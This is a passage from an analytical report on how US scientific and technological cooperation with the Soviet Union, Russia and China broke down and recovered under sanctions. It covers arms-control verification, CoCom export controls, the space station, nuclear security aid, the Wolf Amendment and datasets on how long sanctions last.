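Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, and President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow. He suspended licences for electronics and computers, stopped sales of oil and gas equipment, and refused to renew expiring exchange agreements (Reagan Library, 1981). The space agreement ended on 18 May 1982, the energy agreement on 28 June, and the general science and technology agreement on 7 July, according to official papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*. The transport agreement ended in September 1983,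 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

The break in arms control came on 23 November 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles as new American missiles were arriving in West Germany.

Two of the American measures ended early, even though the Soviet Union had not done what Washington wanted in either case. Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. Carter had said he was confident that other exporters would not fill the gap, but Argentina sold the Soviet Union much of what it needed. Carter's administration had estimated that the embargo would cost American farmers about $3 billion in 1980 unless the government compensated them.

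The other measure targeted a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended his ban on oil and gas equipment to goods that American subsidiaries and licensees made abroad (Reagan Library, 1982). European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. Reagan lifted it that November, while Poland was still under martial law. Pressure from American farmers and European allies could end a restriction largely regardless of how the target behaved.

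### What survived, and why

In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline so their leaders could exchange maps and diagrams as well as text. The two navies also continued to hold the review meetings required by their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

A sanction is supposed to hurt the other side more than the state that imposes it. Closing the hotline would not have done this, because both sides needed it equally, and needed it most when relations were worst. A president also had nothing to gain by cancelling the naval talks, because they gave the Soviet Union no technology and officers held them with little publicity.

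The legal form of the agreements also mattered. The Incidents at Sea Agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice. The science agreements had expiry dates, so Reagan could end three of them by letting them lapse. But expiry dates cannot be the whole explanation, because his administration renewed several others, including those on health, the environment and the oceans.

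American agencies found the work useful, which helps explain those renewals. In 1982, 13 American scientists joined a joint cruise on a Soviet ship, which saved the US ocean agency about $1.25 million. The American participant in a project on polymer concrete learned enough from it to win a contract for building missile bases. Intelligence officials reviewed the projects for military risk, and the government cancelled or changed the few that worried them.

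An agreement could stay in force while the work under it dried up. The Reagan Library papers compare American participation in 1982 with its level in 1979:

| Agreement | 1982 participation as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% |
| Transport | 50% |
| Environment | 45% |
| Agriculture | 21% |
| General science and technology | 11% |
| World oceans | 5% |
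| Energy | 0% |

Issues in Science and Technology's *Finding Safe Zones for Science* argues that joint research withstands political shocks better when it has powerful supporters in both countries, or when few people at home care about the field. The agency that used the ocean agreement strongly supported it, but participation still fell by 95 per cent. A ban on high-level contacts left the environmental agreement without an American co-chairman. Officials warned that several agreements were declining because nobody was starting new projects to replace finished ones.

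The American academy suspended its ordinary exchanges with its Soviet counterpart in 1980, but in June and August of that year it proposed private talks on arms control and international security. The Communist Party's Central Committee Secretariat approved a visit by an American delegation that December, according to a document in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016).

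### Repair after 1985

American officials were drawing up options for cooperation before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Their papers from early 1984 list a new space agreement and more exchanges as steps to take if relations improved. In June 1985, the two sides revived their farm agreement and agreed on scientific cooperation and a yearly exchange of young farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan*.

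Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and signed an agreement on cultural, educational and scientific exchanges. Phillips (1986), in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, pointed out that this agreement simply revived one that had expired after the invasion. Thirteen agreements followed in August 1986, covering programmes for groups such as school pupils, doctors and sports teams.

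Cooperation in space took longer to resume. Officials had met twice by November 1986, and the foreign ministers signed a new agreement in Moscow on 15 April 1987. *Cooperation in Peaceful Use of Space* (1987) reproduces the agreement's project list, whose first item was to coordinate the Phobos, Vesta and Mars Observer missions and share their data. Each country would now mostly fly its own missions and share its findings. This was easier to agree on than a joint flight like their 1975 docking in orbit, but it was less cooperation than they had lost.

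The farm agreement had never lapsed, so a protocol was enough to restart cooperation under it three months after Gorbachev took office. The space agreement had expired, and was not replaced until 25 months after he took office. This suggests that keeping an unused agreement in force saves time later, though the space agreement may also have taken longer because space technology is more sensitive than farm technology.

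In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff at the centres exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, over a dedicated link separate from the hotline, which was for leaders in a crisis. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, four years after the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

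Nuclear parity can't explain the timing, because both sides had secure deterrents when relations collapsed in 1979 and when they recovered in 1985. Cooperation also resumed before the original grievance ended, since Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until February 1989. A change of leader fits the dates better, but only on the Soviet side, and the 1984 papers show that Washington was preparing for better relations before Gorbachev took office. The surviving channels kept officials in contact, but they had been open throughout the break without ending it.

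### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The Senate had not approved it, mainly because the size of Soviet tests was hard to measure. From far away, each side could estimate the size of a test only from its seismic waves. The hard, cold rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits those waves more strongly than the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests would overestimate the size of Soviet ones. American officials accused Moscow of probable violations, but many seismologists disagreed.

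Official talks on a wider test ban had broken off in November 1980, and private scientists acted before governments had reached an agreement. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's test site, and American scientists set up instruments in Kazakhstan that July. The project showed that Moscow would admit foreign monitors, but it could not settle the argument about yields because the Soviet Union was observing a testing moratorium and there were no explosions to measure.

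Government specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to deal with the problem. They decided to test their measuring methods against each other on two real nuclear explosions, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At both sites, scientists from the two countries measured the yield. The American method, called CORRTEX, worked like this:

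1. The team lowered an electrical cable into a hole close to the nuclear device.
2. Equipment at the surface sent pulses down the cable and timed their reflections from its far end.
3. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and shortened it, so the reflections returned sooner.
4. The changing length showed how far the shock wave had travelled at each moment, and therefore its speed.
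5. The scientists calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

The last step relies on the rule that, in the same rock, the distance and time at which a shock wave slows to a given speed grow with the cube root of the yield. Both are therefore twice as large for an explosion with eight times the yield.

The experiment also let scientists check seismic yield estimates against a measurement made beside the bomb. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion, very close to the on-site results. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the limit.

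The uncertainty factor was 1.28 at 68 per cent confidence, which gives a range of 88 to 145 kilotons. If the percentage errors follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent range is about 70 to 183 kilotons. Both sides of the old argument were therefore partly right, because seismology was accurate on average but a single remote reading could not prove that a test this large was legal.

In his statement on the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan called CORRTEX effective and "nonintrusive" and urged Moscow to accept its routine use. "Nonintrusive" understates the intrusion, since the method involves putting equipment next to a rival's bomb before it explodes. The two governments eventually wrote both methods into the treaty's verification rules, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits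 the experiment's success for this outcome. The experiment clearly helped with the technical dispute, but political resistance had weakened before it began, because the Soviet Union had already accepted on-site inspection in the 1987 missile treaty.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the end of CoCom

The United States persuaded its CoCom partners in 1980 to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush dropped that policy only in May 1989, three months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Washington had restored scientific cooperation while the war continued, with the new space agreement two years earlier, but it waited for the withdrawal before easing its policy on technology sales.

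Meanwhile, the Soviet Union bought some banned technology anyway. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, supplied four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each could shape propellers thirty feet across. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls as "spare parts". The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that built submarines, which run more quietly with smoother propellers. Four five-axis machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling machines.

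The sale became public in 1987. By one account, an employee of the Japanese trading company involved had reported it to CoCom; by another, Pentagon analysts uncovered it after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be very useful. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment.

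Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at a cost of more than $100 million, and a Tokyo court later convicted the company and two executives. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Norwegian police also found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported. The police named suspected firms in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Of those countries, only West Germany had responded to their requests for help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

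Congress also wanted an American punishment. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology security, told Multinational Monitor (1987) that the administration opposed a ban on imports from the parent company, and Congress settled for a weaker penalty. Under the executive order in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company lost access to the American market for three years, while the parent firms lost only government contracts. Reagan signed the underlying law on 23 August 1988, six days after American and Soviet scientists measured the explosion in Nevada.

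The allies loosened the embargo substantially only after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. In June 1990 they agreed to remove 30 of the 116 categories on the industrial list and to write a shorter core list, which took effect the next year. The Soviet Union, the embargo's main target, dissolved in December 1991, but CoCom continued for another 27 months, until 31 March 1994. It had operated for more than 44 years.

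CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia as a member. It has a common list of sensitive goods but no designated target country, and each government decides for itself what to sell. The end of CoCom therefore removed the joint embargo but left national licensing rules in place.

### Did the embargo hold the Soviet Union back?

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, targets find ways round them, and allies quarrel. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the lists grow because military and civilian technology overlap, presidents use controls to punish bad conduct, and members of Congress attack officials who let something through. After the invasion of Afghanistan, for instance, Washington pressed its allies to restrict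 even ordinary personal computers.

The study's first lesson, that a joint embargo must keep growing, describes American ambitions better than it describes CoCom. The allied list shrank from 285 items in early 1952 to 116 categories in 1990, a crude comparison that gives the lesson little support. The allies often resisted American proposals, which is the study's third lesson and counts against its first.

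The evidence of evasion is much stronger. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, including about 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Lax controls in one allied country also encouraged firms in another to sell. Toshiba Machine turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

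Lind and Mastanduno cite two experts who thought the embargo had some effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the Pentagon later used documents from a KGB source to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. That starting figure is at least twice Mountain's. Both Pentagon estimates came from officials with a stake in the policy, and neither separates the embargo from other causes of the gap.

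The study emphasizes the Soviet economy more. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process, so stolen technology seldom spread. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

A weak economy can make an embargo more effective, though, because a country that struggles to copy machines depends more on buying them, together with spare parts and the engineers who service them. Kongsberg's contract included five years of service. The elaborate deception over the milling machines also suggests that the Soviet Union could not easily make them itself. The embargo probably delayed Soviet forces by some years in fields such as electronics, but it caused repeated disputes among the allies and did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear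 weapons.

### The dates

The table lists the farm agreement of June 1985 as the first working agreement in its field. Two American teams had visited the Soviet Union in August 1982, but those visits don't count because no Soviet teams made return visits at the time. For nuclear testing, the rupture is the last session of the talks on a wider ban, and the first working agreement is the one that authorised the joint experiment.

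| Case | Rupture | First official contact | First working agreement | Repair time | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural research | January 1980 | July 1982 (planning meeting) | June 1985 | 5 years 5 months | April 1981 for grain; 31 March 1994 for CoCom |
| Nuclear testing | November 1980 | July 1986 (experts' meeting) | 31 May 1988 | 7 years 6 months | 31 March 1994 for CoCom |
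| Space | 18 May 1982 | By November 1986 | 15 April 1987 | 4 years 11 months | 31 March 1994 for CoCom |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 23 November 1983 | January 1985 (foreign ministers) | 8 December 1987 | 4 years | 31 March 1994 for CoCom |

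## After 1989: space and nuclear work with Russia, and legal bans on space work with China

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. In April the US Department of Energy first funded work by American weapons laboratories to help Russian ones guard their plutonium and uranium. That work ended in December 2014 and has not recovered. The International Space Station, which Russia had joined a few months before CoCom closed, kept operating through the 2014 dispute and the worse one of 2022. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA, the US space agency, from spending money on joint work with Chinese institutions without a special certification.

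### The space station

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries run the International Space Station together. Its first modules were launched in 1998. The station has an American-led segment and a Russian one. American solar panels supply most of the electricity, including some for the Russian segment. American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, keep the station pointing the right way without burning fuel.

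Russia supplies most of the station's propulsion. Thin air slows the station a little every day, and it would eventually fall if engines didn't push it back up. Thrusters also hold the station steady when its gyroscopes have absorbed all the twisting force they can and need to reset. The Russian segment, in turn, could do much less without American electricity.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. It had little choice, because the last space shuttle had flown in 2011 and NASA had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules until the American company SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. In May 2014 Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, said that Russia would not keep the station going past 2020, although Washington wanted it to. Nine months later the Russian space agency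 decided to stay until 2024.

Much the same happened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 15 July NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, each agreed to carry one of the other's crew members on its capsules without payment. Eleven days later the new head of Roscosmos said Russia would leave the International Space Station after 2024, but it stayed.

The seat swaps are meant to keep at least one person from each country aboard at all times, which SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* says is necessary to operate the two segments. If Americans flew only on American capsules and Russians only on Soyuz, a fault that grounded one type could leave a segment without its crew. Roscosmos gave this reason when the two agencies extended the swaps to 2025, according to DW's *Russia, US extend joint ISS flights to 2025*.

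The engineers managed with little help from the heads of their agencies. At the end of July 2025 the two heads met face to face for the first time in more than seven years (Isachenkov 2025, *Russia’s space chief visits Washington for first face-to-face talks*). On 14 July 2026 the head of Roscosmos announced that joint operations would continue through 2030 (TASS, *ISS operations extended through 2030*). Russia had previously committed only to 2028.

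Dependence also exposes each partner to faults in the other's equipment. In June 2026 five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared to repair air leaks in a Russian tunnel. Roscosmos settled for more sealant, and it still disagrees with NASA about how serious the leaks are.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

When the Soviet Union collapsed, US officials feared that thieves could steal bomb material from poor and badly guarded institutes. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an estimate that Russia held at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium. A bomb could take as little as 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. If all the material were good enough for weapons, it would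 be enough for almost 40,000 bombs.

A 1993 agreement between the Pentagon and Russia's atomic energy ministry achieved very little. Progress came once the two countries' laboratories dealt with each other directly, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. One of the first projects improved security at a single building of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. In another, a Russian weapons laboratory built a model security system. The atomic energy minister was so impressed that he had the display moved to his headquarters in May 1995.

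The programme grew to cover dozens of sites. American teams paid for fences, cameras, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and databases that track the material. They also trained Russian staff and helped write regulations. GAO puts American spending on projects in Russia at more than $1 billion over two decades. The James Martin Center puts Energy Department funding at roughly $4 billion, probably because it counts more of the programme.

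Russia withdrew in stages, and it had begun before the quarrel over Ukraine:

- In June 2013 the main legal agreement for the work expired. The two governments had just signed a protocol that put the joint projects under a multilateral agreement, as the Arms Control Association recounts, but Russia's Defence Ministry stopped taking part, according to Roll Call (2015). Russia also gave notice that year that it considered the work at its own facilities essentially complete.
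- In May 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, the United States suspended a nuclear research agreement that the two sides had signed the previous September. The Russian state nuclear company, Rosatom, said in a statement carried by Space Daily that it would resume cooperation on "a strict basis of equality".
- In December 2014 Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that Rosatom would accept no more help. They left security work unfinished at eight Rosatom sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015).

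The Americans had planned to keep helping until the end of 2017, so Russia ended the programme about three years early. One of the small, practical losses was a $1 million project to move the guards' building at one site closer to where they might be needed. The two sides had agreed on the project, but Russia broke off cooperation before signing the contract.

Congress then made cooperation harder to resume by barring the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding most new work in Russia, starting in fiscal year 2015. At first, the energy secretary could waive the ban by telling Congress that a waiver served national security and then waiting 15 days. Since fiscal 2017, a waiver has required both an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of defense and state. As of GAO's 2020 report, no energy secretary had used a waiver.

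Some contact survived, mainly with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and led to technical advice on 11 regulations. But American staff could no longer see most of the sites. Experts told GAO that theft by insiders was now the greatest danger, and that Russian managers paid more attention to attackers from outside. The Russian government refused GAO's requests for interviews, so GAO could not check this with the people running the sites.

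### Satellites, from Tiananmen to the munitions list

On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush halted arms exports to China. The halt covered commercial satellites, which American law then treated as munitions. Several companies wanted to launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. In July Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing. On 19 December he waived the restrictions for three satellites, and China launched one of them the following April.

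Congress wrote the sanctions into a longer-lasting law in February 1990, which kept the president's power to waive them in the national interest. Bush and his successor, Bill Clinton, used that power for more satellites. In 1996 Clinton also moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser list of dual-use goods.

That February a Chinese rocket had crashed soon after lift-off with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral's engineers helped investigate and passed on findings without a licence. The affair caused an uproar in Washington, and in October 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list from 15 March 1999. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published its report that May. It concluded that Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had given China knowledge that could make its rockets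 and missiles more reliable. The report came too late to cause the satellites' return to the munitions list, but the committee had begun its inquiry before Congress acted.

The munitions list applied to buyers everywhere, so a law aimed at China also made it harder to sell satellite parts to Europe. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by building satellites without American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese operator in 2007. CoCom had also faced the problem of alternative suppliers, but in this case the restriction itself gave the supplier a reason to enter the market.

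In January 2013 Congress let the president ease the controls for other countries, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list the next year. The same law forbids exporting American satellites and their parts to China or launching them on Chinese rockets, unless the president grants a waiver for a particular case and notifies Congress. The ban has no expiry date.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the satellite controls for lessons about technology decoupling. It found that the controls slowed rivals but did not shut them out, and became less effective as rare technology became common. They worked best while suppliers were concentrated in a few places, and were much weaker once buyers could choose among interchangeable suppliers in several countries. CSET concludes that decoupling can affect when a determined rival gets a technology,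 but probably not whether it does, and expects the same limits in AI.

That finding fits what happened, since China went on to build its own navigation satellites and space station. It is harder to judge how long the controls delayed China, because it might have chosen self-reliance anyway.

### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is an appropriations rider, a condition that Congress attaches to an agency's annual funding. It dates from April 2011 and is named after Representative Frank Wolf. As Payload explains, it bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using any money to plan or carry out bilateral work with China.

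A rider like this restricts spending and doesn't make cooperation a crime, but NASA can do almost nothing without spending money. Even a meeting where neither side pays the other uses staff time and a room. In May 2011 the White House office spent about $3,500 on hosting Chinese officials, and GAO ruled that it had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not use the rider to restrict the president's diplomacy.

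NASA passes the condition on to the universities it funds. Its grant terms apply to partners further down the chain and to work under a "no-exchange of funds arrangement", according to Wichita State University. A paper written only by American and Chinese researchers counts as bilateral. Projects with several countries and some private deals are allowed. In 2017, for example, a Chinese university paid an American company to fly an experiment to the space station.

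Before any bilateral activity with China, NASA must consult the FBI and then certify that the activity carries no risk of passing China technology or data with security or economic implications, and that it involves no knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send Congress the certification at least 30 days beforehand. Wolf has written that the FBI makes the certification, but the rider gives that decision to NASA. A stand-alone bill from July 2025, summarised by Congress.wiki (2025), divides the roles in the same way.

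The procedure has allowed some cooperation. In January 2019 NASA and the Chinese space agency shared information so that an American orbiter could observe the landing site of China's Chang'e-4 probe on the far side of the Moon. In December 2020 Chang'e-5 brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and in 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples. NASA-funded researchers could not safely apply until NASA gave Congress a certification late that year. In April 2025 China approved loans of samples to seven institutions, including Brown University and Stony Brook University, in six countries. This was more than four years after the samples reached Earth, but much of the delay came before China invited foreign applications.

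*Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, counts fewer than 50 NASA certifications, or at most about three a year. It also identifies hundreds of NASA-supported papers that may have involved violations of the rules. The committee favours stricter enforcement, and it began with more than 2,000 publications, some of which had only used NASA's open data. The count of papers is good evidence that NASA monitored its grants poorly, but weaker evidence of how many researchers broke the law.

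The rider expires with each funding law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The latest full version is Section 526 of the funding act for 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*. Since October 2026 the government has run on a stopgap law. Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider should still bind NASA.

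The ban may also spread. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for all federal grants that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every agency, according to a Washington Post report cited in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The stopgap law prevents the office from completing the rules before 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations have complained to Congress that NASA and other agencies are trying to adopt parts of the rules anyway.

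### Why the station lasted

Physical dependence is probably the best explanation for why cooperation in space survived 2014. NASA had no way to send crews to the International Space Station without Russia, and Russia could not run its segment properly without American electricity. The nuclear programme, by contrast, reduced Russia's need for American help as it put up fences and trained guards, so its success made it easier for Russia to leave.

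But dependence protected only the station, not the rest of the relationship, as NASA's 2014 suspension showed. That dependence has also weakened, since SpaceX now carries crews and American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit. Russia and the United States still extended the partnership in 2026. By then they could probably have separated, but only at great expense, for a station they planned to retire within a few years.

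The difference between a statute and an executive order matters less than it first appears, because a waiver helps only if an official wants the cooperation enough to take responsibility for it. Satellite exports resumed within six months because Bush had a waiver. The 1998 law left presidents no power to take satellites off the munitions list, and relief even for allies took more than 14 years. These two cases support the view that statutes last longer, but the energy secretary also had a waiver, and nobody used it.

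Congress can also change a statute when keeping it would do enough harm. A 2000 law barred NASA from paying Russia for work on the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran get weapons. When NASA found it would need Soyuz seats, Congress made an exception in 2005 and later extended it several times.

Who is hurt when cooperation ends explains more of these cases than either dependence or legal form. American help with nuclear security averaged about $50 million a year, according to GAO. Russia's annual nuclear exports were worth $5 billion, and Rosatom had more than $100 billion in foreign orders in late 2014, according to the Stanley Foundation. Russia could easily afford to lose the American money, and other countries would bear much of the risk if someone stole nuclear material. American manufacturers lost sales to friendly countries because of satellite controls,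 so they lobbied Congress and eventually got relief. The Wolf Amendment mostly limits scientists' access to Chinese partners and data, and scientists have much less influence than manufacturers.

Status mattered as well as cost. GAO's interviewees thought Russia would refuse any new arrangement that made it look like a recipient of aid. GAO could not tell whether lifting the American funding ban would make any difference. It might not, since Russia was already pulling out before Congress imposed the ban.

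### The dates

The December 1989 waiver was an American decision, but it allowed both sides to proceed with a launch, so it appears in the table as a working agreement. The Wolf Amendment in 2011 marks a weak rupture because NASA and China had very little joint work to lose. The first official contact in that case was the opening of a US–China dialogue on civil space in September 2015.

| Case | Rupture | First official contact | First working agreement | Repair time | End of the restriction |
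|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station after the 2022 invasion | None; work continued | Contact never stopped | 15 July 2022 (seat swaps) | None needed | No ban on station work; operations agreed through 2030 |
| US–Russian nuclear security | December 2014 | Limited contact continued | None known | Almost 12 years so far | Funding ban from fiscal 2015, renewed every year to at least 2020 |
| Chinese launches of US satellites after Tiananmen | 5 June 1989 | July 1989 | 19 December 1989 | 6 months | None; case-by-case waivers only |
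| Chinese launches of US satellites after the munitions-list transfer | 15 March 1999 | None known | None known | More than 27 years so far | Eased for most other countries in 2014; no expiry date for China |
| NASA's work with China | 15 April 2011 | September 2015 | January 2019 | 7 years 9 months | None; Congress renews the rider with NASA's funding |

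## How long sanctions lasted between 1990 and 2018, and what ended them

CoCom lasted about 45 years, and the Wolf Amendment is still in force after 15. These cases may not be typical, because restrictions that last so long attract the most study. Researchers have made broader counts of sanctions. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) defines sanctions as restrictions that governments impose for political ends on another country, its leaders or bodies linked to them. Sanctions include arms embargoes, aid cuts, travel bans and limits on trade.

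### The termination dataset

The *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) covers 399 cases. They include all the sanctions that the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations such as the African Union imposed between 1990 and 2018, and older ones still in force in 1990. Previous datasets were based on media reports, but this one is based on the official documents that impose, change and remove sanctions (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023, *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*). Official documents are probably better for finding endings, because the media may never report a quiet repeal.

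Each case pairs one sender, the government or organisation that imposes the sanctions, with one target. If the United States, the EU and the UN all sanction the same country, that counts as three cases. Counting senders separately matters because they often stop at different times. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2019) reports that more than 50 of the 109 target countries faced several senders at once, and that the senders lifted their sanctions in the same year less than a third of the time.

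The dataset also contains fewer independent decisions than cases, because one policy can produce dozens of cases. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries, many of them for refusing to guarantee Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. President Barack Obama lifted sanctions of this kind on 44 countries soon after taking office in 2009. If each of the 44 is a separate case, they make up 29 per cent of the 150 American cases in the 2019 data, although one president started them and another stopped them all at about the same time.

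Most of the sanctions had ended by 2018. GIGA's 2019 analysis puts the share at about 85 per cent of 292 cases, while GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions* gives more than 74 per cent of almost 400. The smaller set excludes sanctions imposed after 2015, which had little time to end, but this explains only part of the difference. The 292 cases arose at a rate of at most about 11 a year, so three more years would add around 34 cases, whereas the larger set has about 107 more. The researchers probably also widened what they counted. In the larger set, roughly 295 cases had ended and 104 were still running.

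A sanction can stay formally in force long after it has stopped mattering. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but according to GIGA it has practically no effect on European arms sales there. The embargo has no expiry date or review clause, so nobody has to decide whether to keep it. Sanctions can also return after they are lifted. The United States lifted its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement, then reimposed them after Trump withdrew from the agreement.

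### Average durations

GIGA gives a different average for each sender:

| Sender | Cases in the 2019 data | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 8 years |
| United Nations | 32 | 7 years |
| European Union | 75 | 6 years |
| Regional organisations | 35 | 5 years |

Weighting these averages by the number of cases gives about 7 years overall. Regional organisations have the lowest average partly because many of their sanctions respond to coups. The African Union suspends a country after a coup and readmits it once civilians return to power, which took no more than two years in Mauritania, Guinea and Niger.

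*From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average of about 5.5 years, based on a separate project, the Global Sanctions Data Base. The database covers a longer period and includes any country that imposes sanctions. Its latest release, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The two projects count different things, so the gap between 5.5 and 7 years does not mean that either is wrong.

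Both averages leave out threats that worked. Some governments give in before a sanction takes effect, so senders tend to impose sanctions on those that were willing to resist.

### Why unfinished cases make averages misleading

Suppose governments imposed ten technology restrictions, lifted seven after an average of 5 years, and have kept the other three in force for 25 years so far. Averaging only the seven that ended gives 5 years. Averaging all ten gives (7 × 5 + 3 × 25)/10 = 11 years, which is a minimum because the remaining three will last longer than 25 years.

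Leaving out unfinished cases tends to exclude the longest restrictions, because they have had less opportunity to end. GIGA does not say how it treated unfinished cases, and Kwon and colleagues give the 5.5-year figure only in passing. About a quarter of the cases in the termination dataset were still running in 2018, so including or excluding them could change the average considerably.

One common correction divides the total time in force by the number of endings, which in the example gives 110/7, or almost 16 years. This method assumes that a restriction is equally likely to end in any year, whether it is new or old. That assumption is clearly wrong if the seven all ended at around five years, because the other three then lasted a combined 60 more years without ending. Reporting the share still in force after a given time is more informative. In the example, that share is 30 per cent after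 ten years. This measure can also include an unfinished case by using the fact that it has lasted at least 25 years.

The three long restrictions also account for 75 of the 110 total years in force, or 68 per cent. On average over the period, most of the restrictions in force were therefore long ones, even though most of those imposed were short. The average duration of new restrictions is a guide to how long the next one will last, but a poor guide for one that has already lasted ten years, because the restrictions that were easy to end have ended by then.

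GIGA finds that sanctions are more likely to succeed early on. This is probably partly because targets that expect to lose have little reason to hold out, so those that remain are more stubborn. The remaining targets have also had time to adapt, and may have found other suppliers.

### What brought sanctions to an end

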